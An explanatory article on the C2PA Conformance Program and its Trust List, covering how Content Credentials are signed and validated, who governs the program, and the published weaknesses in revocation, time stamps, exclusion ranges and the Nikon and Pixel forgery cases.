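# The C2PA Conformance Program and Trust List

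## What is the C2PA Conformance Program, and who controls it?

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes a technical standard for recording where a photo, video, sound recording or document came from and how people or software changed it. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded it in February 2021, according to C2PA's *News* page. A record that follows the standard is called a Content Credential. Since June 2025, C2PA has also run a Conformance Program, which assesses products that write or read these records, publicly lists the ones it accepts, and approves the companies that issue the signing certificates those products need.

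### What a Content Credential contains

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera writes a data structure called a manifest into the image file. C2PA (2025), a paper answering common questions about Content Credentials, divides the manifest into assertions, a claim and a signature.

The assertions are statements about the picture. The specification defines 20 standard kinds and requires two of them in every manifest. One is a list of actions, which for a new photograph would contain "created". The other, the "hard binding", contains a hash, a short string of characters that the camera computes from the image data. If anyone later changes a pixel, the same computation gives a different hash, which reveals the change. The camera may add other assertions, such as the time, the GPS position or a thumbnail.

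Each manifest has exactly one claim, which lists the assertions like a table of contents and identifies the tool that built the manifest (Perry and Scouten, 2025, *C2PA & CAWG*). The camera signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a signing certificate. This small file ties the key to a product and uses the same X.509 format as website certificates. A certificate authority (CA) issues and signs the certificate.

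If the photographer later crops the picture in an editing program, the program writes a second manifest and records the original photo in it as an "ingredient". An AI image generator can record the user's prompt in the same way. A file's history is a chain of manifests in which each tool signs the manifest for its own step.

A validator, the software that reads a manifest, reports whether the record is intact and whether the signer's certificate traces back to a list of accepted issuers. C2PA says explicitly that none of this establishes whether the statements are true, so the flooded street could be a film set even if both checks pass.

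### Why a valid signature is not enough

A false record can pass all of these checks. Free software can produce a key and a certificate in seconds, and the certificate can carry any name. Someone could generate the flooded street with an AI model, make a certificate in a camera company's name, and sign a manifest stating that a camera took the picture. The hash would match and the signature would verify, because both checks only establish that nothing has changed since the signing. The early standard even allowed home-made certificates for people who could not get ordinary ones, according to the first version of *Due Diligence Actions*, C2PA's document on possible harms.

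C2PA's *FAQs* therefore overstate the difficulty of faking a Content Credential by saying it would require breaking current cryptography. That is true of altering a record someone else has signed, but a forger can sign a new record with a home-made or stolen key without breaking any cryptography. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the specifications, includes the broader complaint that C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers.

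A validator needs a list of certificate authorities (CAs) whose certificates it can trust. C2PA wrote such a list into version 2.0 of its specification in January 2024, but maintained it internally and unofficially until the conformance program began.

There was a second gap that a list of CAs alone would not have closed. Anyone can build a camera or an app on the specification for free, without joining C2PA or asking permission. The specification sets out what a tool must produce but leaves the engineering to the company. A careless company could leave its signing key where an intruder can copy it, or let users submit any picture for signing, and every resulting signature would still be valid. Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped design the program, described C2PA's difficulty in a talk in May 2025: "you can't control the use of the specification". The remark appears in ToIP's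 *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of the talk that Perry checked. ToIP, or Trust over IP, is a group that writes templates for governing systems of this kind.

### Participants, lists and launch

The program covers three kinds of participant. A generator product is a camera, app or online service that creates and signs manifests. A validator product reads manifests and must report correct results. Certification authorities (CAs) issue signing certificates, and under the program they may issue them only to generator products that C2PA has accepted. The guide *C2PA conformance program* gives the full definitions. It comes from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a partner organisation that promotes the standard and maintains open-source tools for it.

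Accepted generators and validators go on the Conforming Products List, and CAs go on the C2PA Trust List. A CA's entry lists the serial number, fingerprint and validity dates of its certificate. A product's entry lists the company, the file types and, for generators, the highest assurance level the product can claim. The assurance level grades how well a generator protects its keys and its signing process. C2PA can revoke entries on both lists. A separate trust list covers time-stamping authorities, which confirm when a signature existed.

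A validator checking the photograph can therefore trace the camera's certificate to a CA on the Trust List, which implies that C2PA accepted the camera. The home-made certificate can't be traced to any CA on the list.

C2PA opened the program on 4 June 2025, at the Content Authenticity Summit in New York. Some people give later dates because the program opened in stages. In *Raising the bar for trust*, a Content Authenticity Initiative post from after that summer, one of the program's organisers calls the June event a soft launch and announces that the program is now "fully up and running". The June version was numbered 0.1. In November 2025, Perry and Scouten still described it as interim and listed version 1.0 for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark. C2PA froze the Interim Trust List, the temporary list of accepted certificates from the early years, on 1 January 2026, so people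 who date the program from the change of lists give a still later date.

### Who makes the decisions

Formally, C2PA's Steering Committee is the governing authority, a Conformance Task Force administers the program, and the companies behind the products and certificate authorities are the "governed parties". Each company signs a legal agreement with C2PA that sets out its duties and provides for mediation and dispute resolution. The agreement gives C2PA authority over these companies that it never had through the specification.

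The requirements grew out of a list of attacks. A C2PA task force on threats and harms identified the major risks, and the designers rated the controllable ones for likelihood and impact and turned a selection into binding "MUST" statements. Perry and Scouten list six threats:

- someone signs false records with a stolen key;
- someone misuses a genuine generator product;
- an attacker exploits the system on which the product runs;
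- an attacker intercepts or alters traffic between two trusted sources;
- an impostor poses as a conforming product while requesting a certificate automatically;
- someone tampers with the picture or the assertions as the product creates them.

This list omits home-made certificates because the Trust List deals with them. It mostly covers ways of getting a false record signed under a certificate that validators accept, which is much harder for a reader to notice.

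C2PA is legally a unit of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that gives standards groups a ready-made corporate form, and the Linux Foundation manages its money. Under the charter, each Steering Member appoints one person to the committee. The committee tries to decide by consensus; if it can't, three quarters of its active members must approve a decision. The October 2025 version of the charter, in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), has the chairperson determine whether consensus exists. It allows only Steering Members to appeal, and only over errors of procedure.

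C2PA (2024) listed the committee's members in September 2024 as Adobe, the BBC, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony, Truepic and a new member, Amazon. Arm, a founder, and Twitter, which joined in 2021, had already left by then. C2PA (2026) announced in July 2026 that TikTok had moved up to the committee from ordinary membership. If nobody else has left since the 2024 list, the committee has twelve members, so nine votes carry a decision and four can block one. The twelve are one broadcaster, one advertising group and ten technology companies, with no civil-society organisation. Several of the technology companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, make the image generators whose output Content Credentials should help people recognise.

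The July announcement names Clement Wolf as C2PA's chair. Wolf is a director for responsible AI strategy at Google, according to his profile at ITIF, a Washington think tank. Sony describes itself as co-chair as of December 2026 on the page for its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a signing service for photographers. Either Sony became co-chair after July or C2PA left that role out of the announcement.

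### Does the industry certify itself?

Google holds several overlapping roles. It sits on the Steering Committee, and one of its employees chaired C2PA as of July 2026. Another employee, Sherif Hanna, co-chaired the task force that administers the program, together with Yogesh Deshpande of Arm and a third person. Google also runs a CA, and its Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the program's top assurance level.

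These facts don't prove that the Pixel received favorable treatment. The top level rewards keys held in protected hardware, so a company that designs its own phones is an obvious early candidate. But the members may also have designed a level that their own hardware could meet first, and an outsider has little evidence for deciding between these explanations. Under the charter, a member loses its vote when the committee decides on that member's own demotion or expulsion. The charter has no matching rule for decisions on a member's products, so any safeguard has to come from the program's own procedures. C2PA calls the process "transparent and unbiased", but C2PA is the party whose impartiality is in question. Independent assessors would address this concern better than C2PA's assurances, but at launch the program had none and accepted applicants' own statements of compliance.

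The Content Authenticity Initiative compares the program to the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification programs, which are also industry schemes. The comparison is fair for compatibility but weaker for security. The owner of a bad Bluetooth headset finds out within minutes, but a camera that signs false records looks the same as one that signs true ones.

The charge that a few large companies act as gatekeepers, deciding who may sign as trusted, is weaker. C2PA publishes the Certificate Policy for CAs and the security requirements for generator products, so a rejected applicant can at least point to the relevant rule. Any organisation that runs a CA and meets the policy can get on the Trust List. SSL.com, a certificate company without a Steering Committee seat, has done so and now issues C2PA certificates. C2PA also points out that web browsers, PDF software and the European Union's electronic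 signatures all depend on curated lists of CAs. Some such list is hard to avoid because anyone can make a certificate.

The list influences how people read everything outside it. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, the main independent critique on this point, objects that certified authorities decide which signals count as fully trusted, and that the mere absence of C2PA data can count against a picture. The critique concerns the trust model in general, as the organisation did not review the Conformance Program itself. A partial remedy is that validators may accept other lists besides C2PA's, according to Quinn (2025) of the news-industry standards body IPTC, which keeps a list of verified news publishers. But each validator's maker decides whether to accept other lists, and some of the biggest platforms that could display the results belong to companies on the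 Steering Committee.

For small developers, the obstacle is more likely to be cost than refusal. C2PA charges no licence fee for the standard and does not require membership, but every generator product needs the evaluation and the legal agreement before it can get a certificate. Each CA sets its own price for certificates. A fee for the program itself was still being planned in May 2025. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove warns that enterprise prices would shut out small teams. Grove is the chief executive of SSL.com, which sells certificates, and gives no figures on how many developers gave up. SSL.com has offered a free one-year certificate at the lower assurance level since June 2026, according to its product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, but only to applicants who already have a C2PA conformance record. Developers who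 use the offer avoid the certificate fee but still have to prepare diagrams, security documentation and a contract. C2PA does not say on its program page or in its FAQs how long an application takes, which would matter to a team with only a few months of money left.

Contributors can join designated working groups for free, but they have no part in decisions that go to a vote. General membership costs $5,000 a year, and a Steering Committee seat costs $35,000, up from $27,000 in an earlier version of the agreement. Both also require a separate Linux Foundation membership. These fees are much harder for a developer working alone to afford than for Google or Sony.

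Independent photographers have no place in the program as signers. Version 2.0 of the specification removed all references to the identity of people and organisations from the core standard, partly to protect privacy, and the signature now belongs to the product. Photographers who want their name in the record need an additional signed statement under a separate standard from the Creator Assertions Working Group. They depend on the maker of their camera or app for the trusted signature. Sony, for instance, charges $24.99 a year to enable signing in its supported cameras, and only for still images. People with older devices may not have this option, a risk that C2PA acknowledges in the current version of its *Due Diligence Actions*.

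## How is a product admitted, and how does software decide whom to trust?

Before a company's camera or app can sign trusted Content Credentials, C2PA must accept the product, and a CA on the C2PA Trust List must then issue a certificate for it. A validator reading a photograph checks only the certificate, not the Conforming Products List, so it relies on the CA to have checked that the camera is listed.

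### The application

Applicants first fill out an expression-of-interest form on C2PA's website. They then sign the legal agreement, submit an application with supporting evidence, and answer questions from the program's staff. ToIP's May 2025 summary places the agreement after the assessment, but SSL.com's guide, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, describes the two as happening in parallel.

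The main evidence for a generator product is a description of its security architecture. C2PA provides a template for this description in its Generator Product Security Requirements, which set out how makers must protect signing products. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the applicant has to identify the organisation, describe the product and every system it relies on, and explain how it generates and stores its keys. The template also requires a description of the product's protections against misconfiguration, abuse and exploitation. The maker of an online image generator, for instance, would have to explain which servers can use the signing key and what stops a customer from submitting an outside photograph for signing.

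The applicant must also show that the product follows the specification, which means it builds manifests in the right format and handles certificates properly. Validator products must report correct results, but the program sets no security requirements for them, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* points out. The same study criticises C2PA for doing little testing of its own. ToIP's summary describes a plan to introduce independent attestation later.

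If the product passes, C2PA adds it to the Conforming Products List and issues a Conformance Letter. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a short buyers' guide published in July, warns that applicants may face a queue.

### From the list to a certificate

The company takes its letter to an approved CA. C2PA's Certificate Policy sets separate requirements for the CAs that issue certificates and the companies that use them.

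The CA must confirm that the company is real and that the product is the one C2PA accepted. SSL.com checks the company's business registration, whether it is operating, and who may act for it, then validates the product separately. *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates*, instructions from DigiCert, another approved CA, describes a daily download of the Conforming Products List. DigiCert begins its checks only if the company's name exactly matches the name on that list, which must also match the name in the government's register.

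The Certificate Policy forbids CAs from generating the private keys. The company or its device creates the key pair, keeps the private key, and sends the CA the public one in a certificate signing request. A break-in at the CA therefore can't expose the private keys of the cameras it serves. DigiCert replaces any name in the request with the details from the Conforming Products List.

The finished certificate contains the product's record number on that list, its assurance level, and a label that permits it to sign Content Credentials. Since version 2.2 of the specification, from May 2025, the Trust List applies only to certificates with this label, so a certificate that the same CA issued for another purpose, such as signing contracts, doesn't count. A company also can't pass its trusted status to others by using its signing certificate to issue more certificates.

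### Assurance levels

The program has two assurance levels, and the security requirements and the Certificate Policy set separate conditions for each.

Level 1 allows a product to keep its signing key in software. SSL.com's *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions* says this suits editing programs, cloud services and AI platforms because it is easier to build and to run at scale. Level 2 requires hardware-backed key storage and "dynamic" security evidence, which means that an installed copy of the product must prove its condition when it requests a certificate, in addition to the documents the company submitted earlier. C2PA's example is hardware-backed attestation, in which a device's hardware provides evidence that the device and the software running on it can be trusted.

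The difference matters most after a break-in. An intruder who copies a key from software can sign false records with it on any computer until someone notices. A well-protected chip never releases the key, so the intruder can at most misuse the device itself.

The kind of product does not determine its level. DigiCert sells Level 1 certificates to camera makers, whose cameras store the key and sign on the device. It does not offer Level 2 certificates through this service.

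C2PA assigns each generator product a maximum level based on its design, but the certificate for a particular copy may carry a lower one. For example, a camera app can supply the evidence for Level 2 on a phone with a suitable security chip. On an older phone without such a chip, the same app could expect Level 1 at most.

The designers planned four levels but launched with two. According to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, a post on Google's security blog (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), Google was working with C2PA on further levels that would move protections deeper into the hardware. These have not arrived yet. SSL.com's guide to the program, which is recent enough to mention the free certificates the company introduced in June 2026, still describes only two levels.

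### How the Pixel 10 gets its certificates

Lynch and Hanna describe in detail how the Pixel 10's camera app meets the requirements for Level 2. Theirs is the maker's account.

When the phone starts, its hardware begins a chain of checks that extends up to the operating system. The camera app then requests a new key pair, and a separate security chip, the Titan M2, generates the private key and stores it. The phone sends Google's CA the public key with an attestation, a signed statement backed by the phone's hardware. From this the CA can verify that:

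- the security chip really created the key;
- the request comes from a genuine phone that started securely with a certified version of Android;
- the system software received its last security updates recently enough;
- the app making the request is the registered camera app and not an imitation.

The CA issues a certificate only after that. It never asks for a user account, because an account would create a record linking a person to their certificates. Google says its CA also keeps no logs of IP addresses or similar data that could identify the user.

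The phone uses each key and certificate for only one picture. If it signed every picture with the same key, anyone could link a photo someone posted anonymously to one they posted under their real name. A phone that will be offline therefore has to get a supply of certificates beforehand, which C2PA's FAQs confirm is allowed.

Lynch and Hanna add that all of this depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and on both having current security updates. The chip protects the key but can't verify that the data it signs came from the lens. If an attacker took control of the camera app after the CA's checks, the app could submit a false picture and the chip would sign it.

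### Why signatures need a trusted time stamp

Certificates expire, but people may want to check a news photograph decades after it was taken. A validator then has to establish whether the certificate was current when the camera signed the photograph. The camera's clock is poor evidence of the signing time because the owner can set it to any date.

A time-stamping authority (TSA) supplies better evidence. The camera sends it a hash computed from the signature, and the TSA returns the hash with the current time, signed with its own key. The TSA never receives the picture. Its statement proves that the signature already existed at that moment, though the picture could be much older. Without a trusted time stamp, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires, as SSL.com warns on the product page for its certificates. (Researchers have also found ways to replace these time stamps unnoticed.)

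Contacting a TSA normally takes an internet connection, so Google built a TSA into the Pixel 10 that can time-stamp photos offline. The phone keeps a trusted clock in a protected area that the user's date settings don't affect, and synchronises it whenever the phone is online. The clock keeps running offline for as long as the phone stays on. If the phone shuts down while offline, it presumably can't issue trusted time stamps until it reconnects.

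The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a guide for developers, compares a time-stamping authority to a notary, a third party with no stake in the document. The Pixel's timestamps are less independent, because the device that signs the picture also certifies the time. Someone who broke through its hardware protections could falsify both the signature and the time.

C2PA added the TSA Trust List as part of the move to the official lists. Like the main list, it contains the CAs that issue the certificates, not the individual TSAs. The lists have to be separate because the certificates do different jobs. The specification requires a time-stamping certificate to be valid only for time-stamping, so a stolen camera key can't produce trusted time stamps and a TSA's key can't sign pictures.

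### What a validator checks

Suppose an editor receives the photograph of the flooded street, taken with a Pixel 10, and opens it in a validator. The procedure below follows version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials* (December 2025). The validator may carry out the main phases in any order, except that it must look at the time stamp before it traces the certificate.

1. **Manifest.** The validator finds the most recent manifest in the file and checks that its claim has the required fields. If the file contains two competing sets of manifests, the validator treats both as invalid.
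2. **Time stamp.** It checks the TSA's signature, compares the hash in the time stamp with the camera's signature, and looks for the TSA's issuer on the TSA Trust List. A faulty time stamp doesn't fail the photograph. The validator ignores it and uses the current date instead.
3. **Chain.** It traces the camera's certificate, through any intermediate certificates, to a CA on the C2PA Trust List. A CA's entry can have a start and an end date, which allows C2PA to retire a CA without discrediting older pictures that have a time stamp.
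4. **Signature.** It verifies the signature on the claim with the public key from the certificate.
5. **Revocation.** It may check whether the CA has withdrawn the certificate. The specification recommends that the camera ask the CA for this information just before signing and store the answer in the file. It also lets the validator skip an online check, a choice that security researchers have strongly criticised.
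6. **Assertions.** It computes a hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim. This catches anyone who replaced "created by a camera" with something else after the signing.
7. **Image.** It computes a hash of the image file and compares it with the one in the hard binding.

The last calculation has to leave out the manifest, which sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. A generator may leave out other parts too, such as location data, and the validator then adds a notice to its results. The hash can't detect later changes to those parts.

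If the photographer cropped the picture before sending it, the file contains two manifests. The validator checks the signatures and assertions in both, but it can compare the image only with the newer manifest, because the file no longer contains the uncropped original. For the older manifest, it relies on the comparison result that the editing program recorded when opening the picture.

### "Valid" and "trusted"

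In C2PA's guidance for buyers, a Content Credential is "valid" if nobody has tampered with it or with the picture, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also traces back to the C2PA Trust List. The open-source library that many developers use returns the same two results, plus "invalid", according to its documentation, docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*.

The flooded street could get any of the three:

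| What the editor receives | Hash and signature | Certificate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture signed by a conforming camera | Both match | Leads to the C2PA Trust List | Trusted |
| Picture signed with a forger's home-made certificate | Both match | Leads nowhere | Valid, not trusted |
| Picture signed by an older camera under the interim system | Both match | Leads only to the Interim Trust List | Valid; trusted only under the older rules, if the validator applies them |
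| Picture that someone altered after signing | Hash does not match | Makes no difference | Invalid |

Many people would take "valid" in the second row as approval, but it only means that the file hasn't changed since the forger signed it. C2PA's documents also disagree on the term. The specification tells the validator to reject a claim whose certificate doesn't lead to an accepted CA, and lists this outcome among its failure codes, whereas the guidance calls the same record valid. The guidance then advises caution with "missing or invalid" credentials. Under the guidance, credentials signed with a home-made certificate are neither missing nor invalid, so an editor who followed this advice literally would have no reason to be careful with the forgery.

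The definition of "trusted" doesn't mention assurance levels, so a Level 1 app that keeps its key in software gets the same verdict as the Pixel. The level is in the certificate, and a validator could display it, but an editor who sees only the word "trusted" can't tell the two products apart.

Users can make exceptions for signers they know. The specification allows a validator to keep a private store of individual certificates that it accepts without any CA. For example, a newsroom could add a certificate that a freelancer made herself, and its validator would then accept her pictures, though other people's validators would still report them as untrusted.

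### Retiring the Interim Trust List

Before C2PA had rules for CAs, the Interim Trust List determined which signers C2PA's public Verify website recognised. It contained both CAs and individual signing certificates, so a company could appear on it directly.

The list accepted new certificates until 31 December 2025. During that time, the Verify site was to keep showing pictures signed with its certificates as trusted, with a note that they came from an older trust model. C2PA froze the list on 1 January 2026, ending all additions, updates and renewals. Companies can keep signing with a listed certificate until it expires. After that, they need to put their product through the Conformance Program if they want new pictures to be trusted.

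C2PA will always consider a picture valid under the legacy model if the camera signed it while the camera's interim certificate was current. The picture also needs a trusted time stamp, because otherwise a validator can't tell when the camera signed it.

Validators don't have to accept the interim list. One that uses both lists must show users which list a signer is on. One that uses only the official list will label a real news photograph from 2024 the same way as a forger's picture, "valid" but not "trusted". This is partly a result of C2PA's choice not to force early adopters to switch immediately. An untrusted signature on a picture from those years may mean only that the camera was old.

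Public tools took time to switch to the official list. In early 2026, after the interim list was frozen, the Verify site still used it, and the Content Authenticity Initiative said only that this would change "at some point". The July 2026 guidance directs readers to the Initiative's Verify page and defines "trusted" by the official list, which suggests that at least this tool had switched by then.

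## Does a place on the list show that a product is secure?

A place on the Conforming Products List is only limited evidence that a product is secure. It shows that the company described the product's security to C2PA, answered the staff's questions and signed a legal agreement, but not that anyone outside the company tried to break the product.

The Content Authenticity Initiative promises only "baseline assurance", which is closer to the truth than C2PA's own descriptions of the list. In its July 2026 guidance for buyers, C2PA calls a listing "an independent signal" that the product implements the standard correctly and meets "a minimum bar of security". On its website, C2PA goes further and speaks of "stringent technical and security requirements".

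### What C2PA takes on trust

In the program's first phase, companies "self-assert" that they meet the requirements because auditing was complex and the program had to launch quickly, according to ToIP's summary of Perry's May 2025 talk.

A listing is therefore "independent" only in the sense that C2PA's staff, not the vendor, decide on it. C2PA tells buyers that makers of unlisted products "may still self-assert" that they follow the specification, and suggests asking those makers for a short demo or screenshots. Listed companies self-assert too, though C2PA says they must also "demonstrate correctness" before it lists them. The guidance doesn't explain what that demonstration involves. If it is mainly paperwork, a buyer who asks for a demo may see more of the product at work than C2PA did.

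The paperwork still has some value. A company that has to write down where it keeps its signing key may notice that the place is insecure, and a company that lies to C2PA can lose its listing. Neither helps much against mistakes the company doesn't know about.

### The first independent security analysis

The most thorough outside examination is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which Enis Golaszewski of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) and ten colleagues published in April 2026 and revised in June. One of them works at the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, runs the forensics company Hacker Factor and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021, according to a UMBC seminar announcement (2026). The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, some validators, and version 0.1 of the Conformance Program. In a short companion paper for policymakers, they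 extend their criticism of the specification to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

Part of the work uses formal methods, which prove or disprove properties of a system mathematically. The researchers modelled the messages that the camera, the time-stamping authority and the validator exchange in C2PA's core protocols. They analysed the model with CPSA, a program that finds the essentially different ways the exchange can go when an attacker can intercept and alter messages but can't break the cryptography. If the camera and the validator can end up with different values for the same item, the protocol has a flaw that careful programming can't remove. Members of the group had earlier used such methods on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, according to UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*.

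The team tested C2PA against five goals:

| Goal | What has to be true | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the Content Credential | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range | C2PA |
| Time stamp agreement | The generator and the validator agree on the time stamp | The researchers |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict | The researchers |
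| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any part of the file | The researchers |

They conclude that C2PA meets none of them. That is a little too harsh, since C2PA never formally promised the last three. But C2PA has encouraged high expectations by saying in its security considerations that the design aims to prevent "any unauthorized tampering" with the content or the manifest, which most people would take to mean the whole file.

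The group also expected to find flaws. Its web page already describes the specification as vulnerable, though the formal analysis is still only planned. This expectation may have influenced which goals the researchers chose, but it gives no reason to doubt the faults they demonstrated on real files.

### Revocation

If someone steals a signing key, the CA can revoke the certificate, but this only helps if validators check for revocation, which the specification makes optional. The researchers count the optional check against all five goals. A forger with a stolen key can change the picture, the location and the list of edits, then sign everything again. A validator that doesn't check for revocation will report an intact record from a trusted product.

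C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the validator queries the CA about one certificate. The CA can then see the internet address of someone looking at something signed with that certificate. Since the Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture, the query would identify a single photograph. Someone checking a leaked picture in a dictatorship would have good reason not to send such a query.

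*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that C2PA picked the wrong remedy. A CA can instead publish a revocation list, a file that names all the certificates it has withdrawn. The validator downloads the list and looks up the certificate on its own computer, so the CA never learns which picture the user has. C2PA explicitly forbids these lists. Privacy does not seem to require this ban, although a list could become very long if a phone maker that uses one certificate per picture had to revoke all the certificates for a model.

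When a camera signs a file, it can store a status report in the file, which protects the viewer's privacy completely. But the report reflects only what the CA knew at that moment, and people tend to discover a stolen key or a faulty camera later.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera through a firmware update. It aimed the service at media organisations and creators who need "a high level of trustworthiness" in their work.

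About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found that, in multiple-exposure mode, the camera would sign a picture containing an image from a camera without C2PA. He first demonstrated this with a photo of a screenshot. He then got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, so he didn't need to steal the key.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. This stopped it from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. In an e-mail around 19 September, Nikon told users that it was invalidating every certificate issued so far and that credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This affected photographers who had done nothing wrong as well as Horshack.

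The revocation had little effect on what people saw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (22 September 2025) explains that the available validators didn't check for revocation by default. When someone forced the check, Horshack's pictures failed. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source C2PA program, to make the check the default, and said that Nikon had done everything it could. Other checking sites also kept accepting the fakes, according to heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*.

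Golaszewski's team later checked the signed AI image with two validators that had passed the Conformance Program. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, probably by mistake. Nikon announced it in September, and a forced check had already failed by 22 September. November also doesn't fit their own statement that Adobe's tool accepted the picture "over six months later", because their paper came out less than six months after that, on 23 April.

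The case would count against C2PA's admission process only if the Z6 III was on the Conforming Products List, and it probably wasn't. Nikon's launch notice calls the service "compatible" with the C2PA standard but doesn't mention a listing. The companion paper describes the Pixel 10 Pro and both validators as "conforming" but doesn't use the word for the Nikon. The camera could also have relied on the Interim Trust List, which was still open. None of this is proof, but it suggests that the case counts against Nikon's engineering and the validators rather than the admission process.

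The program probably would not have caught the fault, which lay in how two ordinary camera functions worked together. A description of the security architecture could easily omit that interaction. A tester using the camera would have had a better chance of finding it.

Horshack didn't have to open the camera or tamper with its electronics, and tracing the certificate to the official list wouldn't have helped, since Nikon's certificate was genuine. The case therefore also weakens an argument that Goedecke, a software engineer, makes on his blog: that C2PA is fairly robust, apart from physical attacks on cameras, because validators have to trace each certificate to that list.

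### Time stamps that anyone can replace

A time stamp is tied to the camera's signature, but nothing the camera signs refers to the time stamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. The researchers found this through the formal analysis and confirmed it on a real image. Validators displayed the altered date without any warning that it might not be the original.

An honest TSA certifies only the current time, so a replacement timestamp from one can make a picture look newer than it is, but not older. This still matters because people often pass off old disaster pictures as new. A two-year-old photograph of a flooded street could appear to have been signed this morning.

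The flaw is in the specification, and a validator's maker can't fix it alone because nothing in the file shows which time stamp came first. Golaszewski and his colleagues propose recording the time in a signed assertion, where any change would break the signature.

### Parts of the file that the hash doesn't cover

Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a picture's location in the exclusion range, the part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. The researchers changed the GPS position in one of its pictures. ProofMode's validator, another conforming product, didn't detect the change and displayed the false position. Someone could make the flood appear to have happened in another town, and the record would still be reported as intact.

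Leaving the location out of the signed data lets a photographer delete it before publishing a picture and still keep the signature valid. The researchers suggest protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to record what someone has removed.

More parties share responsibility for this problem than for the one with time stamps. The specification permits the exclusion, Google chose to put the location in the excluded data, and the validator displayed it as if it were protected. Any validator could reduce the problem on its own by marking the location as unverified.

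A signer who abuses exclusion ranges can do worse damage. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) published a picture that seemed to show winning lottery numbers hours before the draw. The signature and time stamp were genuine, but the signed record excluded far more of the file than it should have, so Buchanan could edit the picture afterwards. None of the validators Buchanan tried in October 2026 flagged anything unusual.

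Abolishing exclusions wouldn't work, as Buchanan acknowledges. PNG images, for example, contain checksums that the software must recalculate after it puts the signature into the file. If the signature covered those checksums, recalculating them would invalidate it. Buchanan proposes that C2PA specify exactly which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and require validators to reject any other exclusion. That seems a sensible way to allow for checksums without letting signers exclude the picture itself.

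### Credentials that stop working

Arizona's Secretary of State piloted Content Credentials. One image from the pilot passed validation in January 2025. A year later, the unchanged file failed in both the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool and Adobe's Inspect.

The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA says in an older version of its security considerations that manifests can be validated "indefinitely", even after the certificates expire. Both can be true because validation after expiry requires a trusted time stamp, which the specification makes optional. Arizona's file may not have had a time stamp that the validators accepted.

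This hardly matters for a holiday photo, but public bodies have to keep some records for longer than this image's credentials lasted. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months and sets periods of about two years for certain financial records and political advertisements. An office that uses Content Credentials for such files must require trusted time stamps from the start, because nobody can add reliable evidence of the signing time after the certificate has expired.

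### Validators that contradict each other

The researchers found that validators also disagreed about files other than the Nikon picture, including on whether AI had generated them. They blame this partly on manifests that lack information a validator needs, such as the version of the specification the manifest follows. They also blame rules that leave too much to each developer, and the fact that C2PA doesn't examine validators' source code before listing them.

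Validation tools can legitimately disagree, for instance about pictures that only the Interim Trust List covers. The researchers don't say in the companion paper whether Adobe's tool and Verifieddit used the same trust lists and specification version when they disagreed about the Nikon image. Either way, an editor who gets "valid" from one website and "invalid" from another has a problem, and probably can't find out which rules each site applied.

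### What stricter certification would fix

The specification allows most of the faults described so far. A validator can skip revocation checks, accept a replaced time stamp, show an altered location and still comply, so even a perfect compliance audit would find nothing wrong. C2PA has to change the specification to fix these problems.

Certification could catch validators that break the rules and cameras with faults like Nikon's, but it is currently badly equipped to catch either. The program sets no security requirements for validators, even though the validator is the only part of the system that most people ever see, and an attacker who controls one can make it display "trusted" for any picture. Golaszewski and his colleagues say in their abstract that the program certifies products without "defined requirements". That is true of validators' security but too broad a claim for generators,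 because C2PA publishes security requirements for them.

Even those requirements don't guarantee much security. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that Google's Pixel Camera app, which is listed at the program's highest assurance level, could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Unlike the Nikon case, this one counts against the list, because the failure can't be blamed on a careless applicant or a low assurance level.

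C2PA planned to strengthen the program in version 1.0 with "independent attested conformance" and the two extra assurance levels, according to Perry and Scouten. There is no sign that either has been introduced. C2PA's July 2026 guidance, published after the tentative date for version 1.0, names no outside assessor.

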